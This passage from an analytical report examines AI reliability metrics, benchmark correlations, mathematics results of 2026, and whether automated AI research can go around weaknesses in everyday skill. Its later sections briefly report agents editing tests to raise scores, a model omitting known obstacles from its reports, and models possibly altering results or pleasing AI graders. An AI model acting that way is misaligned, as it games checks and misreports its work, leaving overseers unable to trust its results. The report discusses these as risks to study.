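The other departure is that errors are correlated, so they cluster at particular steps. In robot tasks, *Embodied First Exam* (2026) identifies a stage at which failed attempts at the same task commonly stop. In a task that involved clearing up branches and twigs, that stage was getting the first branch into the bin. In one of the paper's two test settings, most attempts that got past the common stopping point went on to pass, but in the other fewer than half did. Where a single stage causes most of the failures, the chance of finishing is close to the chance of passing that stage, however many easy steps surround it.

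Errors can also become more likely as a job goes on. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tests agents on simulated scientific discovery, and some of its campaigns are longer than others but no harder at each stage. On group-testing problems, a model the paper calls Flash succeeded 96% of the time at the middle level and 6% at the longest. According to the paper, older records leave the model's context window in the long campaigns. An agent that has lost its early results may keep making mistakes from then on, which is far worse than a steady 1% error rate.

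Models sometimes fail a task even though they can perform each physical step reliably. *RoboQuest* (2026) gives models tasks in which they must search for, inspect or test things before they act. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were among the frontier models that failed most episodes. Yet such models reliably carried out the physical skills involved when the testers gave them the hidden information. Multiplying the success rates of those skills can't predict this kind of failure, because the calculation leaves out the step of looking for the information.

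### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released in November 2026, measures consistency on short questions rather than long jobs. Kelly and colleagues began with failures that people had shared on social media, such as miscounted objects, then wrote new questions that each test one skill. A question qualified only if it was easy to explain, needed no expertise, and would make a frontier model look absurd for failing it. The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. The three variants in each family change the wording, objects or layout of the original but keep its logic, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

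The main score is family pass^4. A model earns credit for a family only if it answers each of the four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for sixteen correct answers in total. The models can't use web search or code. Of the 18 models Kelly and colleagues tested, GPT-6.2 Astra did best, scoring 100% when one success was enough and 92.4% when all sixteen attempts had to succeed. Faisal reports that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on family pass^4 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, although ARC Prize lists both above 97% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. The weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

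Astra's figures also show that its errors cluster. Faisal reports that it answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try. If the errors had fallen at random across all the prompts, Astra would have completed only about 70% of the families (0.978^16) without a mistake, but it completed 92.4%. The simplest pattern that fits both numbers is that about one family in 13 had an error rate near 30% and the others had none. The real pattern is surely messier, but Astra seems to have no trouble with most of the exam and frequent trouble with a small part of it.

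People make mistakes on these questions too. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt. Astra scored higher, at 97.8%, but its figure covers all the variants, while the raters' covers only the original questions. So the exam does not show that the best models answer simple questions less accurately than people. A fair test of consistency would also require people to answer each of a family's four prompts four times. A person who has understood a question once will probably get it right the next time, apart from lapses of attention.

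### Why more thinking helps less with pictures

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. The two largest groups, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting separate objects (23%). Images appear in 316 of the 544 prompts (58%), so the exam's heavy use of images explains some of the 73% but not all of it.

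Kelly and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned. Extra reasoning improved results on text and symbolic tasks, which include the exam's mathematics, far more than on vision. This is probably because a model can redo a sum from the numbers it was given, but if it misreads a picture, it will reason from the misreading. *VRIQ* (2026), an earlier study of visual puzzles, fits this explanation, tracing around 56% of failures to perception alone, 43% to perception and reasoning together, and 1% to reasoning alone. Its results date from February, before the current models.

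Models fail some visual tasks consistently rather than occasionally. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests models on tasks such as counting the loops in a tangle or the connected regions in an image. In July, GPT-5.5 did best of six frontier models with 9 correct answers out of 85 (10.6%), while three people averaged 96.1%. On 11 of the 17 kinds of task, GPT-5.5 got none of the five questions right. A model that had the ability but was careless would have succeeded more often, so either GPT-5.5 lacked the ability or the test did not elicit it. Repeating the questions would probably have gained little. The comparison did not include GPT-6 or later models, so the gap may have narrowed since.

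### METR's 50% and 80% horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, reports success as a length of time. It gives agents tasks, mostly in software, that it has timed skilled people doing. It then fits a curve to the results that shows how success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the human task length at which the curve predicts that the model succeeds half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts four successes in five. If h is the 50% horizon, the curve can be written as:

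chance of success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls. With b equal to 1, the 80% horizon is exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came very close to this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), with horizons of 59 and 15 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's first estimates in late 2025 were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, a ratio of more than ten.

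If a model had the same small, independent chance of a fatal error in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The actual gap is wider, which implies that length is only part of what makes a task hard for a model. Models fail some tasks that take people twenty minutes and complete some that take them eight hours. The more slowly a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, the more its 80% horizon depends on the short tasks it fails.

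An 80% horizon does not measure how consistently a model repeats a success, as pass^k does, though people often read it as a measure of reliability. A model could reach 80% at some task length by completing four out of five tasks every time and never completing the fifth, which would make it completely dependable for a user whose task is one of the four.

METR's suite has too few long tasks to measure the newest models reliably. In May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours" and said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite. Finding the task length at which a model fails half the time requires many tasks that the model fails. When few tasks are long enough, the estimate is determined by a handful of results and the assumed shape of the curve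 relating success rate to task length.

### Spreadsheet questions asked five times

AA-AnalystAgent, a benchmark by Artificial Analysis, tests whether a model can pick the right figures out of real spreadsheets and reports. In one assignment, the model must use expenditure reports from California's Medicaid programme to calculate what the programme spent on medical transport. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five independent attempts.

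This number doesn't show how often Astra is right on a single attempt. If it failed every time on the other 37.5% of the questions, its average on one attempt would also be 62.5%, and it would lack the ability to answer some questions. If it was right four times out of five on each of them, the average would be 92.5%, and it would only slip occasionally on questions it can answer. Both cases are bad for an employer who wants to use the answers without checking them, because the employer can't tell which questions Astra answers reliably. The score is also OpenAI's claim about its own model.

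### Is unreliability a gap in generality?

If a model lapses equally often in every kind of work, its unreliability is a separate defect from any particular trouble with everyday tasks. For example, it might miss one step in a thousand in algebra, hacking and expense claims alike. Better training or more checking might then improve all its work at once.

The evidence suggests that models lapse unevenly, partly as a generality gap predicts. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a difficult network in all twelve attempts, yet could not reliably answer every simple question about a picture. Its exam errors cluster in a few families, and across all the models tested, most errors involve visual skills that people use all day. To that extent, inconsistency is a generality gap in abilities that a model has acquired but cannot use reliably.

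However, the questions in Humanity's First Exam were chosen because some model failed them, so the exam was bound to find weak spots of this kind. Astra's 62.5% on analysts' spreadsheets is not evidence about everyday competence either, because many people would also find those questions hard. The only way to settle how much of a model's inconsistency is part of the gap is to give models and ordinary people the same questions repeatedly, in both skilled and everyday work.

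Misreadings of what the user wants are harder to classify, because a model that misunderstands a request may do so on every attempt. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but finds it extremely hard to work out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, supported by user complaints rather than a measured failure rate. If it is right, the model is weak in a kind of judgement that people expect of any colleague.

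### Where checking and retrying work

A model that can check its answers with certainty can keep trying until one passes. Its success rate is then pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. At 90% per attempt, three independent attempts raise the success rate to 99.9%. Proof checking in mathematics comes close to this certainty, as does testing a rule against the examples in a grid puzzle.

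In a long job, the timing of checks matters a great deal. With 99% success per step and no repairs along the way, the 318-step task succeeds about 4% of the time on one attempt. Allowing four attempts at the whole task, with a perfect check at the end of each, raises that to only about 15%. If the job is instead split into six stages of 53 steps, with a check after each stage and up to four attempts at it, each stage succeeds 59% of the time on one attempt and 97% within four, so the whole job succeeds about 84% of the time. This takes at most about 65% more steps on average than a single run through the task.

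Most office work lacks a perfect check. Suppose that a checker accepts every right answer but also lets through a share f of the wrong ones, and that the model retries until something passes. If p is its chance of being right on each attempt, then:

share of accepted answers that are wrong = f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p))

With f at 20%, about 2% of accepted answers are wrong if the model is right 90% of the time, and 64% are wrong if it is right 10% of the time. More attempts do not lower either figure, because each one is another chance for a wrong answer to get past the checker. The formula assumes that the model isn't trying to please the checker, but thezvi thinks Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly.

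When no checker is available, a model can answer several times and take the most common answer. This works well for random errors. If each of three independent attempts has a 90% chance of being correct, the majority will be correct 97% of the time. But voting doesn't fix an error that the model repeats, and it may make the error look more trustworthy because all the attempts agree. Asking the same model to look again at a photograph it misread has the same weakness, unless the model can enlarge the image or measure it with a tool.

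Retrying also requires that the first attempt did no harm. An agent can discard a draft spreadsheet and start again, but it can't take back a payment or an email to a customer. Actions like these have to be checked before the agent takes them, often by a person.

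## Whether scientific and general skill rise together

Scientific skill and everyday skill in an AI model could be separate abilities, or both could reflect the same underlying ability. If they reflect the same one, a model that gets better at mathematics should also get better at office work, even if its developer ignores office work. Otherwise, either skill could improve for years without the other. Researchers have studied this question using benchmark scores, which now exist for hundreds of models.

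Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two extreme possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs a model's performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers have to work on each one separately, which they do because customers want models that can do many things.

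In the deep world, benchmarks lie on a single scale of difficulty, and every company's models should master them in roughly the same order, from easiest to hardest. In the contingent world, the order depends on what each company works on. But if companies work on everything at once, most scores will rise together in both worlds.

Difficulty here means difficulty for models, which can be very different from difficulty for people. A generality gap is therefore possible even if one ability explains every score, as in this invented example:

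| Test taker | Science exam | Office errands |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 10% |
| Model B | 75% | 20% |
| Model C | 90% | 30% |
| Typical adult | 30% | 90% |

The models' scores on the two tests are perfectly correlated, yet Model C scores three times as high as the adult on the exam and a third as high on the errands. A correlation shows whether models that score higher on one test also score higher on the other, but not whether they have caught up with people on both.

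### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks and estimates each one's difficulty from the scores of models that took several. For example, if the same models usually score 80% on test A and 20% on test B, then B is harder, and a new model that takes only B and scores 60% will rank above those models.

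Such an index would predict individual scores badly if the tests were unrelated, but Epoch AI found that its index predicts them very well. In late 2025, Epoch AI used principal component analysis to look for anything the index had missed. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between models, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what remains.

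The first component captured about half of the variation in scores. All its weights were positive and fairly similar, so a model with a high value does well on most of the tests. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had the largest weight (0.30). SimpleBench, which asks common-sense questions, and Balrog, in which models play games, each had a weight of 0.27, higher than either of the two sets of research-level mathematics problems in the analysis. Scores on the few tests of everyday or unfamiliar tasks therefore tended to rise and fall with scores on the scientific ones.

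The second component was barely larger than chance would produce. Models scored high on it if they were better at computer and office work, and worse at vision and the hardest mathematics, than their general level would suggest. TheAgentCompany, the simulated software firm, had a weight of 0.42 and OSWorld had 0.35, while the hardest mathematics problems had −0.26. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

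Epoch AI sees this as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. However, the component does not separate science from everyday skill, because it groups the hardest mathematics with visual tests, some of which are easy for people. The weakness was also temporary, since a version of Claude helped prove a famous mathematical conjecture a year later.

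The index's main limitation is that it contains few everyday tasks. Nine of the twelve benchmarks with the largest weights in the first component test mathematics, science, engineering or programming. OSWorld and TheAgentCompany are not among the twelve, and ARC-AGI-3 and OSWorld 2.0 did not yet exist. Epoch AI also filled in many missing scores using the five most similar models, which may have made the general component look stronger than it is.

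Models with similar scores on such an index can still differ on simple questions. According to thezvi, Epoch AI's index rates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra about equally. On Humanity's First Exam, the test of simple questions, GPT-6.2 Astra's main score was nearly 19 points higher. The exam's strict scoring magnifies small differences in accuracy, so the two models may be closer than this gap suggests.

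### Better models or just newer ones

Scores on almost any two benchmarks will be correlated if the models span enough years, because a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at nearly everything. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means the models rank in the same order on both and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated. For benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, the median was still 0.68. Epoch AI warns that a wide spread of release dates raises these figures.

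Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove this effect. Across 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, one factor explained 90% of the variation. After he subtracted the score expected from each model's release date, one factor still explained 77%. So a model that scored higher than expected for its release date on one benchmark usually did so on the others.

This still doesn't establish a single underlying ability, because large and small models often come out in the same month and the large ones do better at most things. Krakauer's five benchmarks also cover only general knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. His result suggests that academic skills rise together, but it doesn't show whether everyday skills rise with them.

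Krakauer also argues that models are becoming more specialised. On four of the benchmarks, the main factor explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released after September 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The second figure comes from only four models, and he says he can't confirm the change statistically.

Other researchers have disagreed about the number of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an early analysis of 29 models that found three related factors, including comprehension and reasoning. It also describes a 2024 study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac that found a general factor and a narrower one for knowledge, reading and writing. Ilić and Gignac concluded that the scores reflected achievement, meaning what a model has learned, rather than intelligence. The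 number of factors depends partly on which models and tests researchers include, so finding a single factor in a set of academic tests is weak evidence about other tests.

### Tests closer to everyday skill

A few studies compare the usual benchmarks with tasks that test for the generality gap more directly. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, confirmed that one factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten standard benchmarks. They then gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people: completing a pattern, searching boxes for hidden tokens without rechecking empty ones, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without notice.

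The models' average results on these tests correlated strongly with their standard benchmark scores (0.86). The exception was completing patterns shown as images, where the correlation was only 0.09. Scores on that task correlated instead with scores on ARC-AGI-2, the coloured-grid puzzles (0.87). With only six models in that comparison, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.99.

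The result suggests that models' skill may differ between text and images rather than between science and everyday life. In the box search, GPT-5 scored 0.631 out of 1 when it saw only images and 0.989 when it also received the same information as text. People averaged 0.90. On text versions of all three tests, the best models matched or exceeded the human range. These models date from 2025, but Humanity's First Exam found many visual perception errors a year later.

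*AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark of visual tasks for agents, correlates more closely with a science test than with another visual test. It reports a rank correlation of 0.59 with GPQA Diamond, slightly below what Epoch AI found for benchmarks in different categories, but only 0.44 with ChartQA-Pro, a test of reading charts. We would expect the opposite if science and visual skill were simply separate.

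Scientific and general skill could also separate if skills developed for science don't carry over to ordinary conversation. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) tested for this with logic problems. Reasoning models almost always gave the everyday answer when it matched formal logic, but did so much less often when the two differed. Such differences are common. If a parent says "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $5", most children will infer that they won't get the money if they don't mow it, although this doesn't follow in formal logic. A model that rejects the inference is correct by the rules of formal logic but has applied the wrong standard for the conversation. Clearer instructions might change its answer.

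### Mathematics beside the everyday tests

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Its hardest level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

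Between those dates, in June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of the test with 43 Tier 4 problems instead of 50, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The correction can't explain much of the rise, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% overall would have meant only about 9% on the rest.

The table places Tier 4 beside the main score for each kind of failure. Where possible, the later figure is from August or September 2026.

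| Test | Earlier result | Later result | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | Corrected set with fewer problems |
| ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles | 3.0% (May 2025) | 95.0% (September 2026) | Same hidden set |
| ARC-AGI-3 games, Standard harness | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | Small change to scoring in April |
| OSWorld-Verified, short computer tasks | 23.0% (July 2025) | 86.0% (August 2026) | Same tasks, different agent setups |
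| OSWorld 2.0, full completion | 20.6% (June 2026) | 44.3% or 31.4% (Claude Opus 5) | Two results listed for the same setting |
| Pokémon | Red unfinished (early 2025) | FireRed finished (by July 2026) | Different game and harness |
| Vending-Bench 2 | just under $5,500 (by February 2026) | $15,515 (September 2026) | Same simulated business |
| Humanity's First Exam, all attempts correct | none | 92.4% (November 2026) | New test |

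Other skills appear to have risen along with scientific skill. Scores on research mathematics and the grid puzzles rose from nearly 0% to nearly 100% over almost the same period. Performance on short computer tasks also improved greatly, and performance on the unfamiliar games improved within months of their release. GPT-6 Astra produced the September results for mathematics, games and the vending business, so a model that led in science also led in several areas where its predecessors had failed.

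Models do worse on long office jobs than on Tier 4 mathematics problems, even though most mathematicians could not solve a Tier 4 problem outside their specialty. Part of the gap comes from scoring. A mathematics problem needs one correct final answer, while a single missed checkpoint makes an OSWorld 2.0 job incomplete. Supporters of the deep view can also say that long office jobs are harder for models. But they could say this about whichever benchmark models mastered last, so the order in which models master benchmarks cannot by itself prove them wrong.

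Comparing how models rank on different tests is a better way to test the deep view, and the order often changes. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the better models at long office jobs, but its vending machine earned less than half as much as Claude Opus 5's. Inkling 2 Small nearly matched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the grid puzzles but fell far behind it in the games, though it may have used a different harness. Chance or test conditions may explain some of these reversals, but such large ones would be unlikely if the scores all depended on a single ability.

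### A proof and a puzzle game

GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026. This contrast was the most striking evidence that scientific and general skill are separate.

Much of the contrast disappeared when OpenAI corrected the harness. The model's score on the public games nearly tripled, so it trailed the average human tester by about 10 points instead of 35. It could also solve some other unfamiliar puzzles. OpenAI points to a run in which it beat the first stages of Baba Is You, a game where the player changes the rules by pushing words around.

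The comparison was also uneven in ways the new settings did not fix. It set the best result on one mathematics problem against an average score over many games. Many agents worked on the proof in parallel, while a single agent played the games. A fairer comparison would use as much computing power on the games as on the proof, or average the model's success over many open mathematics problems.

GPT-5.6 Sol's mix of abilities was still quite unlike a person's, since few people who do slightly worse than average at puzzle games can prove research conjectures. But the gap between its mathematical and game-playing ability was much smaller than the famous pair of results suggests. GPT-6 Astra's score in the games two months later also makes it unlikely that strong mathematical ability prevents a model from learning to play them.

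### The mathematics results of autumn 2026

AI mathematics advanced quickly that autumn, but checking of the results has been uneven. Much of the checking uses Lean, a programming language that mathematicians can write proofs in. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the axioms, however fluent the argument is.

In September, OpenAI and a separate group including the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced results related to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), OpenAI had fully formalized its results in Lean. Buckmaster said his group had Lean-verified proofs of the three results it made public, but was holding back a fourth until Lean finished checking it.

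On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes work, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). They include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem. Many come with Lean proofs. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the others could contain errors, so the 722 manuscripts can't all be counted as established theorems.

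The Riemann hypothesis is the best-known and most closely checked result. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some simple known ones, have real part 1/2. If he was right, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as mathematicians had hoped. According to Anthropic, an earlier attempt by Claude did not settle the question but led to a smaller new result.

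On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude over about six weeks. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the next day, the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

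A valid proof is no use if it proves something easier than the original problem, so the checkers used two tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matches the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib already defined it. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The checkers also ran the proof through several independently written kernels. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to appear in another.

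The proof also covers a generalized version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not broader versions. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

Official recognition will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, but only after it has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. In December the institute had not decided whether to award the prize to Alpöge, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). There is very strong evidence that the proof is correct, but the Oxford mathematician James Maynard notes that no human yet fully understands it.

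These results show how far mathematical skill has risen, but they give almost no evidence of whether everyday skill rose with it. Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, and OpenAI has not released the model that wrote the manuscripts. Without scores on everyday tasks for either model, nobody outside the companies can compare the two kinds of skill. Alpöge also steered Claude towards a promising approach, so the proof doesn't show what the model would have done alone.

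### What timing cannot show

Scores on different benchmarks can rise together because one ability improved or because developers worked on all of the benchmarks. Laboratories know which tests the public watches and can train for them. Krakauer points out that ordinary intelligence testing has no such feedback, because nobody redesigns the people between tests. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, rose soon after its release, which could mean that models had become generally better at learning or that companies had started training them on similar games.

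A delay is just as ambiguous. Models may lag on long office jobs because these jobs need an ability that mathematics doesn't develop, or because companies started training for them later. The choice of tests may also bias the comparison, since Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them. If so, a list of well-known failures will make everyday skill look more separate from scientific skill than it is.

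Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that they could not have practised, then checking whether the scores follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell what is unusual for it. A developer could avoid this problem by giving one copy of a model extra training in mathematics alone, then comparing its scores on everyday tasks with those of an unchanged copy. If the extra training raised scores on many kinds of everyday task, that would be much better evidence of a shared ability than two benchmarks improving in the same year.

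## The argument that automated science can go around the gap

The go-around argument is that AI could automate science while models are still weak at unfamiliar and everyday tasks. It has four premises:

1. Much research produces results that people or programs can check cheaply, by proof, by running code or by measurement.
2. Developers can train models on checkable work, and models can retry it until it passes, so unreliability matters less.
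3. Research doesn't require the everyday abilities that models lack, or else people, tools and purpose-built harnesses can supply them.
4. AI that speeds up AI research can then mend the weaknesses that remain.

If premises 1 to 3 are true, AI could do much of the research work despite its weaknesses. Automated science means AI doing nearly all of that work, so the argument also needs premise 4 to cover the rest.

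### Results that are cheap to check

A result is easy to check when checking it takes much less work than finding it. Finding two whole numbers larger than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while, but confirming that 83 × 97 is correct takes only seconds. Formal proofs are easy to check because a program can verify every step, even when the proof took months to find. The results of much programming are too, since a developer can run two versions of a program, compare their outputs and see which is faster.

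Models can also do some of the checking. In the CORE-Bench benchmark, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. This kind of check confirms that the data and code produce the published numbers, but not that the data were sound or that the paper explains them correctly.

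The main objection is that checking can be expensive even in computer science. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) count coding, many parts of mathematics and optimizing algorithms among the easier tasks to verify. Within AI research, they expect AI to help more with making a finished model run efficiently than with designing a new architecture (the overall structure of a neural network). An engineer can time a program almost at once to see whether it runs faster. But an architecture that improves a small model may not improve a large one, and finding out can require an expensive training run. Premise 1 is therefore true of much research, but perhaps not of the most important research.

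### Training on checks and trying again

A good check is also useful during training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the steps that led to high scores. Nobody has to write out the correct solutions, so developers can produce many practice problems.

Retrying can also make an unreliable agent productive. bhavsarpratik's *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes autoresearch, a system that made roughly 700 attempts to speed up the training of a small language model. Only 20 of the changes were kept, but they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by 11%. A 3% success rate would make an office assistant useless, but autoresearch's failures used up little more than computing time, because it needed only occasional successes (pass@k) and not an unbroken run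 of them (pass^k).

This works only if the check is sound. bhavsarpratik warns that agents under pressure to raise a score will exploit any flaw in how it is calculated. For example, an agent whose goal is to make a program pass its tests might edit the tests.

Even without cheating, an imperfect check lets many errors through when good ideas are rare. If one idea in 10,000 is good and an experiment wrongly passes one bad idea in 1,000, about ten of every eleven ideas that pass will be bad. A second, independent test would remove most of these errors. In the autoresearch example, the improvements also worked on a model with twice as many layers, so they probably weren't due to luck.

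Reading an agent's own account of its work is a much weaker check. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit obstacles it knew about from its reports, according to the company's safety documentation, quoted by thezvi. OpenAI also warns that a model could alter results or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments, and that automated checks and human review might both miss such errors.

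### Research without a general agent

The fullest defence of Premise 3 is Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which predates today's models. Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, treats research and development as a collection of tasks that developers can automate one at a time. Some of these tasks are part of developing AI itself, so automating them would speed up the production of better AI without requiring a single agent that understands everything or rewrites itself.

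Drexler calls the result "comprehensive AI services", where a service is a system that performs some kind of task, such as translation. When people need something new, the services that develop AI build another service to do it. In his slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he concludes that "automated service development is general intelligence". He also separates learning from competence, much as Chollet separates intelligence from skill. A translation service doesn't have to be able to learn a puzzle game, as long as the development process can produce another service that plays it.

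Current models are less specialised than this, since a single model can write proofs, code and emails. But companies do divide research among large numbers of agents. About 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

Some of the known weaknesses don't matter for much research. A model can prove a theorem without being able to close a moving advertisement, and a searchable log can make up for a limited memory. Research taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth running, is harder to do without, but models may be improving at it. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

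The trouble with having people supply the missing abilities is that they can then hold up everything else. At Anthropic, human review of code became the constraint as Claude wrote more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

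Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that was sped up, and s is how many times faster that part became. Suppose writing code takes 75% of a project's time and reviewing it takes 25%. If AI writes the code ten times as fast, the project goes about three times as fast. Even if coding were instant, the project would go only four times as fast unless review also sped up.

Having people fill in for the models is therefore a good way to get more science, but it can't produce automated science. Purpose-built harnesses have a similar limit if people must design a new one for every field. To remove that limit, models would have to build the harnesses themselves, as Drexler's development services would, and the models' record so far is mixed. In Pokémon, the strongest Gemini model could maintain its own harness, but the weakest did worse when it tried.

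### Coding first, then AI research

The best-known account of how premise 4 might come true is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding by March 2027. Its AI coders still have poor research taste and coordinate badly in large groups, but they can quickly build training environments that teach these skills. The company automates AI research by August and has superintelligent AI by the end of the year, before industry is transformed.

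There are good reasons to expect this order, since coding and much of AI research happen entirely on computers, where checks are quick, and AI companies are the first to use their own systems. But in Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, fully automated coding makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve only about four times as fast, because the company still needs good ideas and computing power for experiments. A scenario also can't show that narrow skills will lead to broad ones, so the case for premise 4 depends on what is happening inside real companies.

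### How much AI research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development (R&D) Claude performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way for the public to follow what happens inside AI companies. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 to AL5. The shares below come from Mint's report, and the first two follow from the report's statement that AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the work.

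| Level | Meaning | Share of the work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | No AI involvement, or less than collaboration | under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | over 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | AI finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution by itself | none |

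Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% six months later, but this share doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up progress. If the shares referred to staff time, and Claude saved all the time on the tasks it led and none on the others, Anthropic would work about 35% faster (1 / 0.74). The actual speedup could be higher because Claude probably saves some time on the collaborative tasks too, or lower because people still spend time supervising the tasks it leads.

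Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages. It acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that having AI evaluate AI-generated work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

In November, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met its High threshold for AI self-improvement, the first model released outside the company to do so. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High capability in general as enough to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as enough to create unprecedented ones. For self-improvement, it set High at roughly the benefit of giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024, and Critical at fully automated AI research. A model can therefore be rated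 High without being able to do AI research on its own.

The system card lists five tests:

- finding out why an OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs;
- writing a small program that does a calculation faster than an existing one, with the same output;
- reducing the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy;
- improving a trained model at a given task, within a fixed budget of time and computing power;
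- training a model on competition data and comparing its predictions with held-out examples.

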